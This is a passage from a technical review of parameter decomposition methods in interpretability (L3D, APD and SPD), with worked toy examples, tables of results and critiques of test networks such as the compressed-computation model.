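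Each component was tested by moving the weights of a 360-million-parameter model along its direction. The table shows how many times more the predictions changed on a component's 16 top examples than on random examples. The middle column shows results for the same factorisation applied to the gradient for the predicted answer alone, which takes less compute.

| Task | Fisher matrices | Predicted answer only | Gradient clusters |
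|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment, 2 answers | 16.5 | 16.9 | 3.8 |
| topic, 10 answers | 22.0 | 25.5 | 14.2 |
| intent, 151 answers | 12.5 | 15.5 | 10.4 |
| trivia, open answers | 45.1 | 51.1 | 33.0 |

Both factorisations beat clustering, which supports the idea that several factors act on one input. The version that stores one gradient per input needs less compute and did slightly better than the one that uses full Fisher matrices, but it mostly finds whatever pushes the model towards its top answer. On the topic task, the model made the same prediction on all the top examples for 95% of this version's components, compared with 36% for the Fisher version. L3D lies between the two. It stores one gradient for each pair of an input and a random reference, and the random references bring in other outputs.

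### Sensitivity and removal

All three methods measure responses to small changes in the weights, and these can disagree with the effect of removal in both directions.

A component can be necessary and have no gradient, like the piece of a ReLU neuron that keeps it switched off. Random references don't solve this problem, although Chrisman and colleagues hope they will average out irregularities in the loss landscape. A new reference changes only how the outputs are weighted, and every gradient is still taken at the same parameter values. If no output responds to a small change in the piece, no choice of reference will detect it. Fisher matrices also miss such components because they are built from first derivatives of the outputs, even though the formula for the KL divergence is second-order in $\delta$.

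L3D's own measures can't detect such an omission, because a component with zero gradient adds nothing to the reconstruction error, and the intervention tests cover only directions that L3D has already found.

L3D can also make the opposite error, counting a direction as active even though the network has nothing there to remove. Suppose a network computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ with weights $(1, 0)$, so it ignores its second input. On an input where only $x_2$ is nonzero, the gradient points entirely along $w_2$, because increasing that weight would change the output. The gradient score avoids this mistake by multiplying the gradient by the component itself, which is zero in this case.

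Removing an L3D direction from a network isn't well defined. Each direction has length 1 and an arbitrary sign, and the directions need not add up to the weights, so nothing determines how much of one to subtract. The strict definition of "active" therefore can't be applied without first deciding how much of each direction the network contains. In the five-feature network, Chrisman and colleagues could switch a feature off by moving the weights far enough along its direction, but they note that this is less straightforward in more complex networks. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) include L3D among parameter decomposition methods but reserve the term "ablation-based" for APD and its successors.

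*What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for whole layers, treating gradient size and the effect of ablation as different quantities rather than two noisy estimates of the same one. The effect of ablation also depends on the size of the layer's weights and the curvature of the loss.

Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that L3D depends on local gradients being a good guide to larger changes, which they call somewhat surprising. They suspect it works because large networks have more parameters than they need, and they warn that a different training algorithm might remove this property.

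### Editing with small steps

L3D gives directions that can immediately be used to change a network by adding a multiple of a direction to the weights. Chrisman and colleagues also suggest two extensions that they did not try. The first is to fine-tune a model only along selected directions, such as those involved in flattery or refusals, while keeping the original weights frozen. The second is to choose the reference deliberately, so that the pair differs only in the behaviour of interest.

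The L3D experiments on the story model and the image classifier used minimal compute and little tuning. L3D needs no forward passes with components removed, and it can work on any part of a network separately. Memory is still a constraint, so the experiments covered only one block of each model.

Results from a later method, *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026), give some idea of how well gradient directions work for editing. The paper fine-tuned a small set of added weights in Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 examples, then split the loss gradients for those examples into 500 directions. Moving the added weights along one direction raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving them the opposite way lowered it to 0%. Another direction cut the rate of requests for missing input from 50% to 0%. These are the best results over five step sizes and both signs, scored by matching simple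 text patterns.

Most of the 500 directions were less useful. For 457 of them, the gradients of the top examples had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, and Rosser considers the majority noise or overly broad mixtures. This similarity poorly predicted which directions would steer well. It was only 0.103 for the bulleted-list direction, while a direction for yes-or-no answers had a similarity of 0.647 but raised the share of such answers by just 12 percentage points.

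## A hidden identity matrix: learning to predict which components can be removed

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) returns to components that add up to the weights, and tests them by removing them. There is no well-defined way to remove one of L3D's directions, and APD used gradients to estimate the effect of removing a component. In SPD, small networks learn to predict how far each component can be removed on a given input, and random removals test these predictions throughout training. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) also wanted to avoid choosing the number of active components in advance, as APD requires.

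### One training step

SPD decomposes each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one subcomponents $u_c v_c^\top$, which are initialized randomly. Each subcomponent has its own small network, usually with one hidden layer of 16 GELU neurons. This network takes the dot product $v_c \cdot a$ of $v_c$ with the incoming activations $a$ and outputs the causal importance $g_c$, clipped to between 0 and 1. An importance of 0 means the network predicts that multiplying the subcomponent by any number from 0 to 1 will leave the model's output unchanged. An importance of 0.95 means it predicts this only for multipliers from 0.95 to 1.

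One step of training has six parts:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs and record the activations that enter each matrix.
2. Compute every subcomponent's importance on every input.
3. Draw a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input, and set its multiplier to $m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$. The multiplier is equally likely to fall anywhere between $g_c$ and 1.
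4. Run the network with all its matrices masked in this way and compare the output with the original.
5. Repeat the comparison once per matrix, masking only that matrix.
6. Combine the losses and adjust the subcomponents and the importance networks. The original network stays fixed.

Write $f(x \mid m)$ for the output with all matrices masked and $f(x \mid m^l)$ for the output with only matrix $l$ masked. With $N$ weights and $L$ matrices, the total loss is

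$$\frac1N\sum_{l}\Bigl\lVert W^l-\sum_c u^l_c v^{l\top}_c\Bigr\rVert^2+\beta_1 D\bigl(f(x\mid m),f(x)\bigr)+\frac{\beta_2}{L}\sum_l D\bigl(f(x\mid m^l),f(x)\bigr)+\beta_3\sum_{l,c}\lvert g^l_c(x)\rvert^p$$

The first term makes the subcomponents sum to the original weights. The next two are reconstruction losses. A pass with random multipliers in every matrix is noisy, but masking one matrix at a time gives a cleaner signal. The last term pushes every importance towards 0. Without it, the importance networks could output 1 for everything, and no mask would remove anything.

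The power $p$ can be greater than 1 in SPD, though this would be a mistake in a sparse autoencoder. At $p = 2$, an autoencoder could halve the penalty by replacing one feature of strength 1 with two of strength ½. If SPD split a necessary subcomponent, both halves would be necessary and have an importance of 1, so the penalty would double.

### How training corrects a wrong prediction

In APD, the comparison of outputs trained only the selected components. In SPD, a subcomponent with an importance of 0 still has an average multiplier of ½, and the gradient that reaches it is proportional to the multiplier. Training can therefore change its reading or writing direction if it does damage on inputs where it supposedly plays no part. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extends SPD to transformers and gives the same reason for random masks, that a subcomponent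 can become active again after its importance has dropped to 0.

The importances learn from the same comparison, because the multiplier $m_c$ grows with $g_c$ at the rate $1 - r_c$. When shrinking a subcomponent harms the output, the gradient raises its importance, and the penalty pulls the other way. Suppose a subcomponent contributes 1 to a network's only output. With multipliers drawn between $g$ and 1, the average squared error is $(1-g)^2/3$. Adding a penalty of $\beta_3 g$ puts the minimum at

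$$g = 1 - \tfrac32\beta_3$$

With $\beta_3 = 0.003$, the value used for the five-feature network, this gives an importance of 0.9955. The penalty lowers the importance slightly and hardly affects the subcomponent's length, whereas APD's penalty shortened the components.

A clipped output has no slope when its input is outside the range from 0 to 1, so an importance could get stuck at 0 or 1. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) therefore let the importances used for the masks fall slightly below 0. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) called negative importances a bad idea and blamed them for a misleading result in another toy network.

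### The two-piece neuron under random masks

On input (1, 3), the neuron with pieces $P_1 = (2, 0)$ and $P_2 = (0, -1)$ outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(2m_1 - 3m_2)$. With both pieces intact ($m_1 = m_2 = 1$), the output and both gradient scores are 0, although deleting $P_2$ alone raises the output to 2.

Suppose SPD starts by marking both pieces as fully removable. The neuron then turns on whenever $m_2 < \tfrac23 m_1$, which happens in one draw in three. For example, $m_1 = 0.9$ and $m_2 = 0.2$ give an output of 1.2 instead of 0. The ReLU then has a slope of 1, so the gradient is nonzero and raises the importance of $P_2$. SPD also uses gradients, but it takes them at randomly masked weights, where a neuron that is normally off may be on. A fixed mask that removed both pieces completely would leave the output at 0, and SPD would learn nothing from it.

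If $P_1$ stays removable and $P_2$ has importance $g$, the average squared error is

$$\frac{(2-3g)^4}{72\,(1-g)} \quad \text{for } g \le \tfrac23$$

and zero for any higher $g$. The correct importance for $P_2$ is therefore ⅔, because the neuron stays off as long as two thirds of $P_2$ remain. With a penalty of 0.003, the importance would settle at about 0.60, where fewer than 1% of draws turn the neuron on.

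If SPD learned the pieces itself, merging these two would reduce the total importance needed. The whole weight vector $(2, -1)$ is a rank-one matrix, so it can be a single subcomponent. On input (1, 3), that subcomponent gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(-m) = 0$, so its importance is 0. On input (1, 1), it needs an importance of 1, while the separate pieces would each need 1.

### Five features through an identity matrix

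Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) first repeated APD's test on the network that copies features through a narrow layer. They then made the test harder by inserting an identity matrix $I$, which returns its input unchanged:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I\, W x + b)$$

The five columns of the embedding matrix $W$ should again be separate subcomponents, because each matters only when its feature is on. The identity matrix acts on all features in the same way. It has rank two, so it must split into at least two rank-one subcomponents, and nearly every input with a feature on should need both. The expected total is $5 + 2 = 7$ subcomponents. For the larger network, with 40 features in ten dimensions, it is $40 + 10 = 50$.

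SPD found these numbers in both networks. In the smaller network, SPD started with 20 subcomponents for the embedding. Five each learned one column, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. Two of the identity's subcomponents kept a substantial size, and they summed to $I$. The table compares the columns of $W$ with the subcomponents that match them best.

| Network | Mean cosine | Mean length ratio |
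|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD's components were 7% to 11% too short, while SPD's are within about 3% of the right length. The cosine is also more informative here than it was for APD. A single APD component equal to the whole of $W$ would have scored 1, but each SPD subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, so its columns are all parallel and can't match five columns that point in different directions.

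APD did not find the right components in the networks with an identity matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) call these networks unmanageably difficult for APD, but they give no figures and don't analyse the failure. One complication is that the identity is needed whenever any feature is on. If it counts as one component, the right average number of active components rises from 0.25 to about 0.48 in the smaller network, so APD would need a different $k$. SPD used the same penalty with and without the identity, but it still needed some tuning for network size, with $\beta_3 = 0.003$ and $p = 1$ for five features and $\beta_3 = 0.0001$ and $p = 2$ for forty.

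### Why the identity does not split into five

It may seem wasteful that an input with one feature on needs two pieces of the identity. Could each feature have its own piece instead? Take the idealised pentagon, and let $n_c$ be the vector of length 1 along column $c$ of $W$. The matrix $n_c n_c^\top$ passes that column through unchanged, so a single piece would be enough for a single feature. But the five pieces add up to too much:

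$$\sum_{c=1}^{5} n_c n_c^\top = \tfrac52\, I$$

To make the pieces sum to $I$, we have to scale each one by 0.4. The first piece then passes on only 40% of the first column, and the other four together supply the remaining 60%. Every input needs all five pieces, so the importance penalty is higher than with two.

We could also keep the five pieces at full strength and add a remainder of $-\tfrac32 I$, marked as removable. This is a small version of the false decomposition into expert networks. It passes the loose test on any input with one feature on, because removing the remainder and the four other pieces leaves exactly the right signal. But when the first feature is 1, a mask that keeps the remainder and drops the other four pieces reverses the signal, and the first output falls from 1 to 0. A mask that drops the remainder and keeps the other four makes the signal 2.5 times too strong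 and raises the output to 3.17. Most random masks are less extreme, but they still change the output, so this split has a high reconstruction loss.

The correct split still leaves the individual pieces partly arbitrary. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

is as valid as splitting the identity along its two axes. Only the sum describes what the network does.

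Five distinct features pass through the identity matrix, but SPD finds two pieces that are nearly always active. SPD describes what the layer does to the features, and this layer does the same thing to all of them. The result may not be very informative to someone who wants to know which features pass through the layer. A transcoder could list those features, and with a larger dictionary it could divide them ever more finely.

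The objection is stronger when a layer contains several mechanisms that are always in use. In a public exchange about Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 method, a commenter suggested that it relies on components that affect only a small share of tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that it can find components that are active on almost every token, but conceded that it would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if every token used all of them. In the toy network, we know that the two always-active pieces form one mechanism because the researchers put the identity matrix there. In a trained language model, two separate mechanisms that are always active could look the same as those two pieces.

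### Predicting importance from a single number

Each importance network receives only its own subcomponent's reading, which may not contain enough information to predict how much of the subcomponent can be removed. In the two-piece neuron, $P_2$'s reading is −3 on both input (1, 3) and input (0, 3). On (1, 3), two thirds of $P_2$ must stay, but on (0, 3), $P_1$ contributes nothing and $P_2$ can be removed completely. $P_2$'s importance network gives the same output for both inputs, so it must either protect $P_2$ on both or allow some error on (1, 3).

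Christensen and Smith describe the same problem in text. If a sentence mentions a "river bank" and then a "bank manager", a subcomponent may read the same value from both occurrences of "bank", even though the second probably matters more for what follows. They therefore put a small attention layer before the importance networks, so that each prediction can use information from other positions.

Later layers can also matter, because they determine whether the network uses a subcomponent's output. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that layer-by-layer predictions may mark some subcomponents as active unnecessarily, and they suggest giving the importance networks information from the whole network.

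A more powerful predictor raises a concern that also applies to sparse autoencoders. If only a very complicated function can detect a feature in the activations, it's unclear whether the network itself represents that feature. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) consider this less of a problem for SPD. An importance sets only the lowest multiplier a mask may use, and the actual multiplier is random, so the predictor can't reliably switch off unimportant subcomponents, as the five-piece identity required.

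### Self-repair

Removal can also mislead because later parts of a network compensate for what is missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from a language model and found that another layer made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to form.

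Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such self-repair for individual attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary training text. It was usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes more than replaced the lost effect. They traced part of it to the final layer normalisation, whose scaling changes when a head's output is missing, and another part to small groups of neurons that normally cancel some of a head's effect.

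A two-part example shows how this affects causal importance. Let $A$ contribute 1 to the output, and let $B$ add whatever is missing:

$$y = m_A + m_B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - m_A) = 1 - (1-m_A)(1-m_B)$$

Deleting either $A$ or $B$ leaves the output at 1, while deleting both reduces it to 0. If SPD marks both as removable, the average squared error is ⅑, and raising either importance to 1 removes the error. If SPD protects $A$, then $A$ is causally important, although the output does not depend on it in the usual sense, since removing it alone changes nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) also distinguish causal importance from this usual sense of dependence. But SPD could protect $B$ instead for the same penalty, and would then mark $B$ as active even though it adds nothing in the intact network.

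Backups are hard to find by removing one part at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had documented eight backups for three attention heads that copy the right name into the output. The paper first ranked the other 141 heads by the effect of removing each from the intact model. This ranking barely separated the backups from the rest, scoring 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking the heads by how much their effect grew once the three main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94.

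SPD's masks weaken many subcomponents at once, so they can show that at least one of $A$ and $B$ must stay. Partial removal may also help. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the capacity to compensate is always present, and that replacing an activation with zero, its mean or a value from another prompt applies different doses of the same intervention. Random multipliers sample many doses instead of one. However, the importance penalty doesn't reward SPD for reporting the backup as well as the main part. Vigouroux and Sharkey note that nobody has yet solved the problem of lost redundant mechanisms, even for decompositions of a whole network.

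### Grouping and merging

SPD finds rank-one pieces of single matrices, which researchers must then group into complete mechanisms. This is easy for the identity matrix, because its pieces are active on almost the same inputs and the correct grouping is known. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) later developed a clustering method but rarely used it, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually. They also note that testing ungrouped pieces makes the strict condition stricter. If two pieces of an inactive mechanism cancel each other out, SPD has to mark both as active.

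The reverse also happens, when one subcomponent contains two mechanisms. The network that copies features sometimes stores them in pairs that point in opposite directions. If the first two columns of $W$ are $w$ and $-w$, their subcomponents add up to another rank-one matrix:

$$w e_1^\top - w e_2^\top = w\,(e_1 - e_2)^\top$$

This merged subcomponent's reading is positive when the first feature is on and negative when the second is on. With one feature on, it needs an importance of 1, the same as the separate subcomponents would need in total. With both on, it still needs only 1, while the separate subcomponents would need 2, so SPD's losses slightly favour merging. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) saw signs of this in language models, where some subcomponents seemed to contribute to two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of the reading. They added a penalty on how often each subcomponent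 is active, which favours splitting such subcomponents.

### What random masks miss

SPD tests randomly chosen masks from the permitted range, so it can miss harmful masks that are rare. Suppose a network has 10,000 removable subcomponents, and each contributes 0.001 of interference to an output, half of them positive and half negative. Under random masks, the total has a standard deviation of about 0.03, which is probably harmless. A mask that keeps all the positive contributions and removes all the negative ones produces a total of 5. SPD would almost never draw such a mask, which is why the 2026 method also searches for harmful masks.

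Random masks also rarely come close to removing every removable subcomponent. With only 20 removable subcomponents, the chance that all their multipliers fall below 0.1 is one in $10^{20}$. But a researcher would want to study the sparse network that remains when all of them are removed. Christensen and Smith therefore added a loss computed with each multiplier set to its predicted importance. They also found that a decomposition based on very few inputs can use idle subcomponents to build a computation that the original network doesn't perform. To discourage this, they masked random subsets of layers and left the other layers intact.

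SPD's original tests used only toy networks with known or expected answers. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* lists this as a limitation, along with the amount of compute SPD needs and its remaining sensitivity to training settings.

Cao and colleagues doubt that learning from the final output works well in larger models, because the training signal has to pass back through every later layer. They compared SPD's 2026 successor with their own method, which trains the pieces of a matrix to reproduce that matrix's immediate output. They measured interpretability by how often a language model could pick out the one text of five that didn't belong to a given component. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with their method and 20% with the successor, the same as guessing. Adding their local loss to the successor improved its results, but their own method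 still did better.

This is a serious warning about scaling, but the comparison covered only one matrix per model, and the successor was designed to decompose all of a network's matrices together. Their method also drops the requirements that the pieces sum to the original weights and survive arbitrary removals, because both requirements had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Without them, the hidden identity could split into five full-strength pieces, one for each feature.

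## One hundred functions in fifty neurons: two methods disagree

Braun and colleagues trained a network to compute more functions than it has neurons. This is a harder case than the hidden identity matrix, and all the weights to be decomposed were learned in training. APD, which selects components by gradient score, and SPD, which learns how far each subcomponent can be ablated, give different results for one of the network's two matrices.

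### The network and its neurons

The network receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1. Each is zero with probability 0.99, so on average one is on. For every input $x_i$ it should output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$, which doubles positive numbers and leaves negative ones alone. A fixed random matrix $W_E$ gives each input its own direction in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. One MLP layer with 50 ReLU neurons reads from this stream and adds its result, and the transpose of $W_E$ turns the total back into 100 outputs:

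$$\hat y = W_E^\top\bigl(W_E x + W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} W_E x)\bigr)$$

The residual stream carries $x_i$ to the output by itself, so the MLP layer only has to compute the 100 ReLUs. The trained network computes all 100 about equally well, though none perfectly, rather than giving 50 of them a neuron each and leaving out the rest. When one input is 1, the matching output is about 1.6 instead of 2. Braun and colleagues suspect that larger weights would raise the loss overall.

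They called this "compressed computation" rather than "computation in superposition" because the latter depends on sparse inputs, and they could not establish whether their network's solution does.

To see which neurons serve which function, they multiplied how strongly neuron $n$ reads input $i$ by how strongly it writes to output $i$:

$$\text{contribution}_n(i) = (W_E^\top W_{\text{out}})_{in}\,(W_{\text{in}} W_E)_{ni}$$

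A neuron that reads input 7 with strength 0.5 and writes to output 7 with strength 0.4 contributes 0.2 to function 7. If input $i$ is positive and all other inputs are off, the contributions of the neurons that switch on add up to the slope of the MLP layer's part of the output, which is about 0.6 here. Most functions use several neurons, and each neuron contributes to several functions.

### APD's answer and the half-ablation test

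Braun and colleagues decomposed only $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$. They started with 130 components because components often died during training and they needed enough left for 100 functions. They also trained the active components to reproduce the neurons' activations as well as the final output.

APD found a component for each function. Each component includes a part of $W_{\text{in}}$ that reads the input and a part of $W_{\text{out}}$ that writes the result, and it computes its function with the same neurons as the original network. The contributions were somewhat too small, as the pentagon's columns were.

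Braun and colleagues next tested whether components could be removed when their inputs were off. They set one input to 1 and deleted 50 components at random, always sparing the one for that input. The output barely changed. When they included that component in the 50, the output changed a great deal. This test comes closer to the strict definition of "active" than APD's own training does, because it removes inactive components in many combinations. But they drew only 10,000 samples from about $5 \times 10^{28}$ ways to choose 50 of the other 99 components, and they always removed components completely, never partially.

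They repeated the test on ordinary training inputs and plotted the losses. Keeping the relevant components gave much lower losses overall, but the plot for each version of the test had two peaks because some components also computed part of a second function. Suppose component 12 also computes part of function 30. On an input where only function 30 is on, the test keeps component 30 but deletes component 12 about half the time, which makes the loss high. If the test deletes component 30 instead, the loss is lower in the runs that keep component 12.

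### Why 1.28 components per input

With 100 inputs that are each on 1% of the time, the natural setting for APD's average number of active components is 1. But the number of active inputs varies from batch to batch, and at that setting about half of all batches would contain more active inputs than APD could select components. Braun and colleagues chose 1.28 to make this very rare. Their explanation uses a batch of 256, where APD can make 327 selections and the number of active inputs averages 256, with a standard deviation of 16.

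The drawback was that nearly every batch had more selections than it needed, which spread some functions over several components. When Braun and colleagues allowed exactly one component for each input with a single active number, the loss was large for a sizeable minority of the functions. When they allowed an average of 1.28 components, the loss was low for all of them. They also attribute much of the shrinkage to the extra selections.

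Training with a setting of 1 reduced this spreading, but more components then fully computed two functions. When a batch has too few selections for all its active functions, a component that computes two of them lowers the output error, even though its higher rank raises the simplicity loss.

Restricting each component to rank one in each matrix, as SPD does by design, nearly solved both problems, at least in a two-layer version of the network. A rank-one piece of $W_{\text{in}}$ always drives the neurons in the same proportions, so it can't fully serve two functions that use different neurons.

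### SPD's answer: fifty pieces that act as one

Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) found that SPD's result for the input matrix agreed with APD's. SPD split $W_{\text{in}}$ into 100 subcomponents, one per function, with contributions very close to the original network's. The number of subcomponents is weak evidence, because the researchers gave SPD exactly 100 to start with.

SPD decomposed the output matrix differently. It used 50 subcomponents for $W_{\text{out}}$, and a single active input made many of them causally important. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret them as one rank-50 component that carries the whole layer's result back to the residual stream, like the two pieces of the hidden identity matrix. They had considered both answers possible beforehand.

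The position of the ReLUs helps to explain why the two matrices differ. The 100 inputs enter along linearly independent directions, so a piece of $W_{\text{in}}$ can respond only to its own input. When that input is off, the piece outputs exactly zero, and removing it changes nothing. If each output has its own piece of $W_{\text{out}}$, then when only function 1 is on, the piece for output 2 still reads the neurons that functions 1 and 2 share and writes a small error to output 2. No ReLU follows to remove this error, so deleting the piece changes the network's output. If nearly every piece has to stay on nearly every input, the importance penalty favours as few pieces as possible, and a matrix of rank 50 needs at least 50.

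Bushnaq and colleagues believe that APD split the output matrix wrongly because the number of active components was poorly chosen. Some arithmetic supports this. If the output matrix were one component, an input with one number on would need two components, one for $W_{\text{in}}$ and the shared one for $W_{\text{out}}$. About 63% of inputs have at least one number on, so the average would be $1 + 0.63 = 1.63$, which is more than 1.28. But this assumes that negative inputs need components too. Perhaps they need none, since the ReLU of a negative number is zero, and then the average is only about 0.89, which is below 1.28. APD's penalty on rank also discourages a rank-50 component, whatever the count. Bushnaq and colleagues did not report testing their explanation by running APD with other counts.

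They give two further reasons to prefer their answer. SPD's masks did not show components that partly served a second function, and its contributions matched the original network more closely than APD's did. The second comparison isn't quite fair. Braun and colleagues calculated each APD contribution from one component's share of both matrices, while the SPD formula combines one subcomponent of $W_{\text{in}}$ with the whole of $W_{\text{out}}$, so splitting the output matrix can't introduce any error.

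### The importance penalty

SPD's result depends on $\beta_3$, the weight of the penalty on causal importances. Bushnaq and colleagues varied $\beta_3$ and examined which subcomponents became important when they set a single input to 0.75.

When the penalty was too small, one input activated many subcomponents of $W_{\text{in}}$. When it was too large, the importances in $W_{\text{in}}$ fell far below 1, and $W_{\text{out}}$ split into roughly one subcomponent per function, many of which also had small importances for other functions. This decomposition of $W_{\text{out}}$ is close to APD's. SPD can therefore produce either decomposition of $W_{\text{out}}$, and the basis for choosing between them is the reconstruction loss, which was high at the larger penalty.

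Bushnaq and colleagues argue that any penalty above zero would work in an ideal case, with noise-free training, exact arithmetic and inactive mechanisms that have no effect on the output. The last condition fails here because the functions share neurons, so someone has to decide how much of the resulting interference a decomposition may lose. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest estimating the interference's likely size and keeping the reconstruction loss no higher than that. They still think $\beta_3$ can be set much less precisely than APD's count.

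### Two and three layers

Both groups spread the neurons over more than one MLP layer to test whether the methods could find mechanisms that span several layers. With 25 neurons in each of two layers, APD found components that used neurons in both. The half-ablation test gave similar results to before, but more components computed two functions.

SPD again found one subcomponent per function in each input matrix, while the output matrices together formed a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues then added a three-layer network, which they say APD could not handle because of its sensitivity to training settings. SPD's output component there had rank 51. Its settings changed with depth:

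| Setting | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| neurons | 50 | 25 + 25 | 17 + 17 + 17 |
| functions | 100 | 100 | 102 |
| starting subcomponents per matrix | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| weight $\beta_3$ on importance | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |
| neurons per importance network | 16 | 16 | 128 |
| training steps | 30,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |

The deeper networks give better evidence for the number of input subcomponents, because SPD started with several times more of them than it needed. But the results varied with the random seed, possibly because some starting values were unfavourable. In the two-layer network, the contributions were also slightly too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain why.

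### Does the network compute 100 functions?

Both methods treated the network as computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues challenged this first in a post (2025) and then in a paper of the same title, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026).

They start from the residual connection. The 100 random directions in $W_E$ are nearly at right angles, but not exactly, so each output also receives a little of every other input. The MLP layer can lower the loss by correcting these errors. Its real target is therefore

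$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^\top W_E$$

where $M$, the mixing matrix, has zeros on its diagonal and entries of about 0.03 in size elsewhere.

A network that computes 50 ReLUs perfectly and ignores the others has a loss of 0.0833 per function. In the 2025 post, the trained network's loss is about 0.06, which had seemed to prove that it did more than 50 functions' worth of computation. Bhagat and colleagues trained the MLP layer directly on the target above and varied $M$. With $M = 0$, the layer no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. With random mixing matrices it did, and its advantage grew with the size of the matrix entries up to about 0.03. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing, its loss immediately returned to 0.0833, so the mixing had not merely helped training find a better solution.

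A short calculation shows why. Setting one input at a time to 1, with the rest at 0, and writing the MLP layer's 100 outputs as a column each time gives a 100 by 100 table. Every column is a combination of the same 50 vectors, one per neuron, so the table has rank at most 50. Without mixing, the correct table is the identity matrix, and any table of rank 50 or less differs from it by a total squared error of at least 50, or ½ per input. Averaging over input values between −1 and 1 divides the ½ by 6, which gives 0.0833. So when only one input is on, no arrangement of 50 such neurons can have a lower error than ignoring half the functions.

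With mixing, the correct table is $I + M$. Its 50 smallest singular values are mostly below 1, so leaving them out raises the loss less. For the embedding that Braun and colleagues used, the same calculation gives a loss of roughly 0.065 if the neurons do nothing on negative inputs, close to the trained network's 0.06. This explanation also fits another finding of Bhagat and colleagues, that the neurons read and write mostly within the space of the top 50 singular vectors of $I + M$.

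They have not fully worked out the trained solution. The weights they built by hand from $M$ alone beat 0.0833 for some sizes of $M$ but did not match the trained network. Their conclusion that it is an unsuitable model of computation in superposition doesn't depend on fully understanding the trained solution, and the experiments with $M = 0$ make that conclusion convincing.

### What the critique does to the ground truth

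The critique weakens the claim that these experiments recovered a known answer, but it doesn't make either decomposition false, since each describes weights that the network really has. The inputs arrive along 100 independent directions, so the 100 subcomponents of $W_{\text{in}}$ would be a valid split whatever the neurons went on to compute. Finding them shows that a method can identify those directions, but not that it can untangle functions computed in superposition.

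The supposed ground truth for $W_{\text{out}}$ changed from 100 pieces to one between the two papers. The developers had tuned APD's count to give the mechanisms they expected, but when the expected answer is in doubt, matching it is no longer evidence that the settings were right.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repaired the test bed by removing the residual connection, and with it the mixing, and by training the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. A network can ignore half the functions, or compute all of them at half strength with small errors spread over the other outputs. With squared error, both strategies have a loss of ½ per input at best. With the fourth power, the loss is still ½ for the first but only about 0.06 for the second, because many small errors add up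 to far less than one large one.

The new network computed all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half of them. Each function switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve sets. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations from one function's set of neurons to another function's set of the same size, the largest output always moved to the second function. They plan to use the network to test APD and SPD.

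The dispute over the output matrix may remain unresolved even for this network. Its output matrix is almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse (the closest equivalent of an inverse for a non-square matrix) of the input matrix, which suggests a single operation on the whole layer. But each function is read out from mostly the same neurons that encode it, which suggests 100 separate pieces. As in the original network, functions that share neurons leak into each other's outputs, and no ReLU follows to remove the leak. If a decomposition must reproduce the leak, nearly all of the output matrix is active whenever any function is, but one piece per function could be enough if the leak can be left out.

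## A 67-million-parameter language model: removals chosen by an adversary

SPD learns how far each rank-one subcomponent can shrink without changing a network's output, and checks these predictions with random masks. Its first tests used small networks without attention. Christensen and Smith extended it to transformers. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) then decomposed an entire small language model, using an optimizer to search for the most damaging removals.

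### An induction circuit and two athletes

Christensen and Smith began with a toy transformer that has two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLP layers. Its input is a list of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 128. One special token appears twice, first at a random place and then at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed it the first time. In the first layer, the position after the special token attends to its predecessor and records that it follows the special token. In the second layer, the final position attends to the position with this record and copies its token. Researchers call this two-step mechanism an induction circuit.

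SPD recovered both steps. It used one subcomponent for each query and key matrix and one for the first layer's value matrix, mostly active at the positions where the circuit needs them. It used eleven for the second layer's value matrix, about five of which were active at the position whose token the model copies. Christensen and Smith explain that a single rank-one subcomponent can't carry enough information to tell 128 tokens apart.

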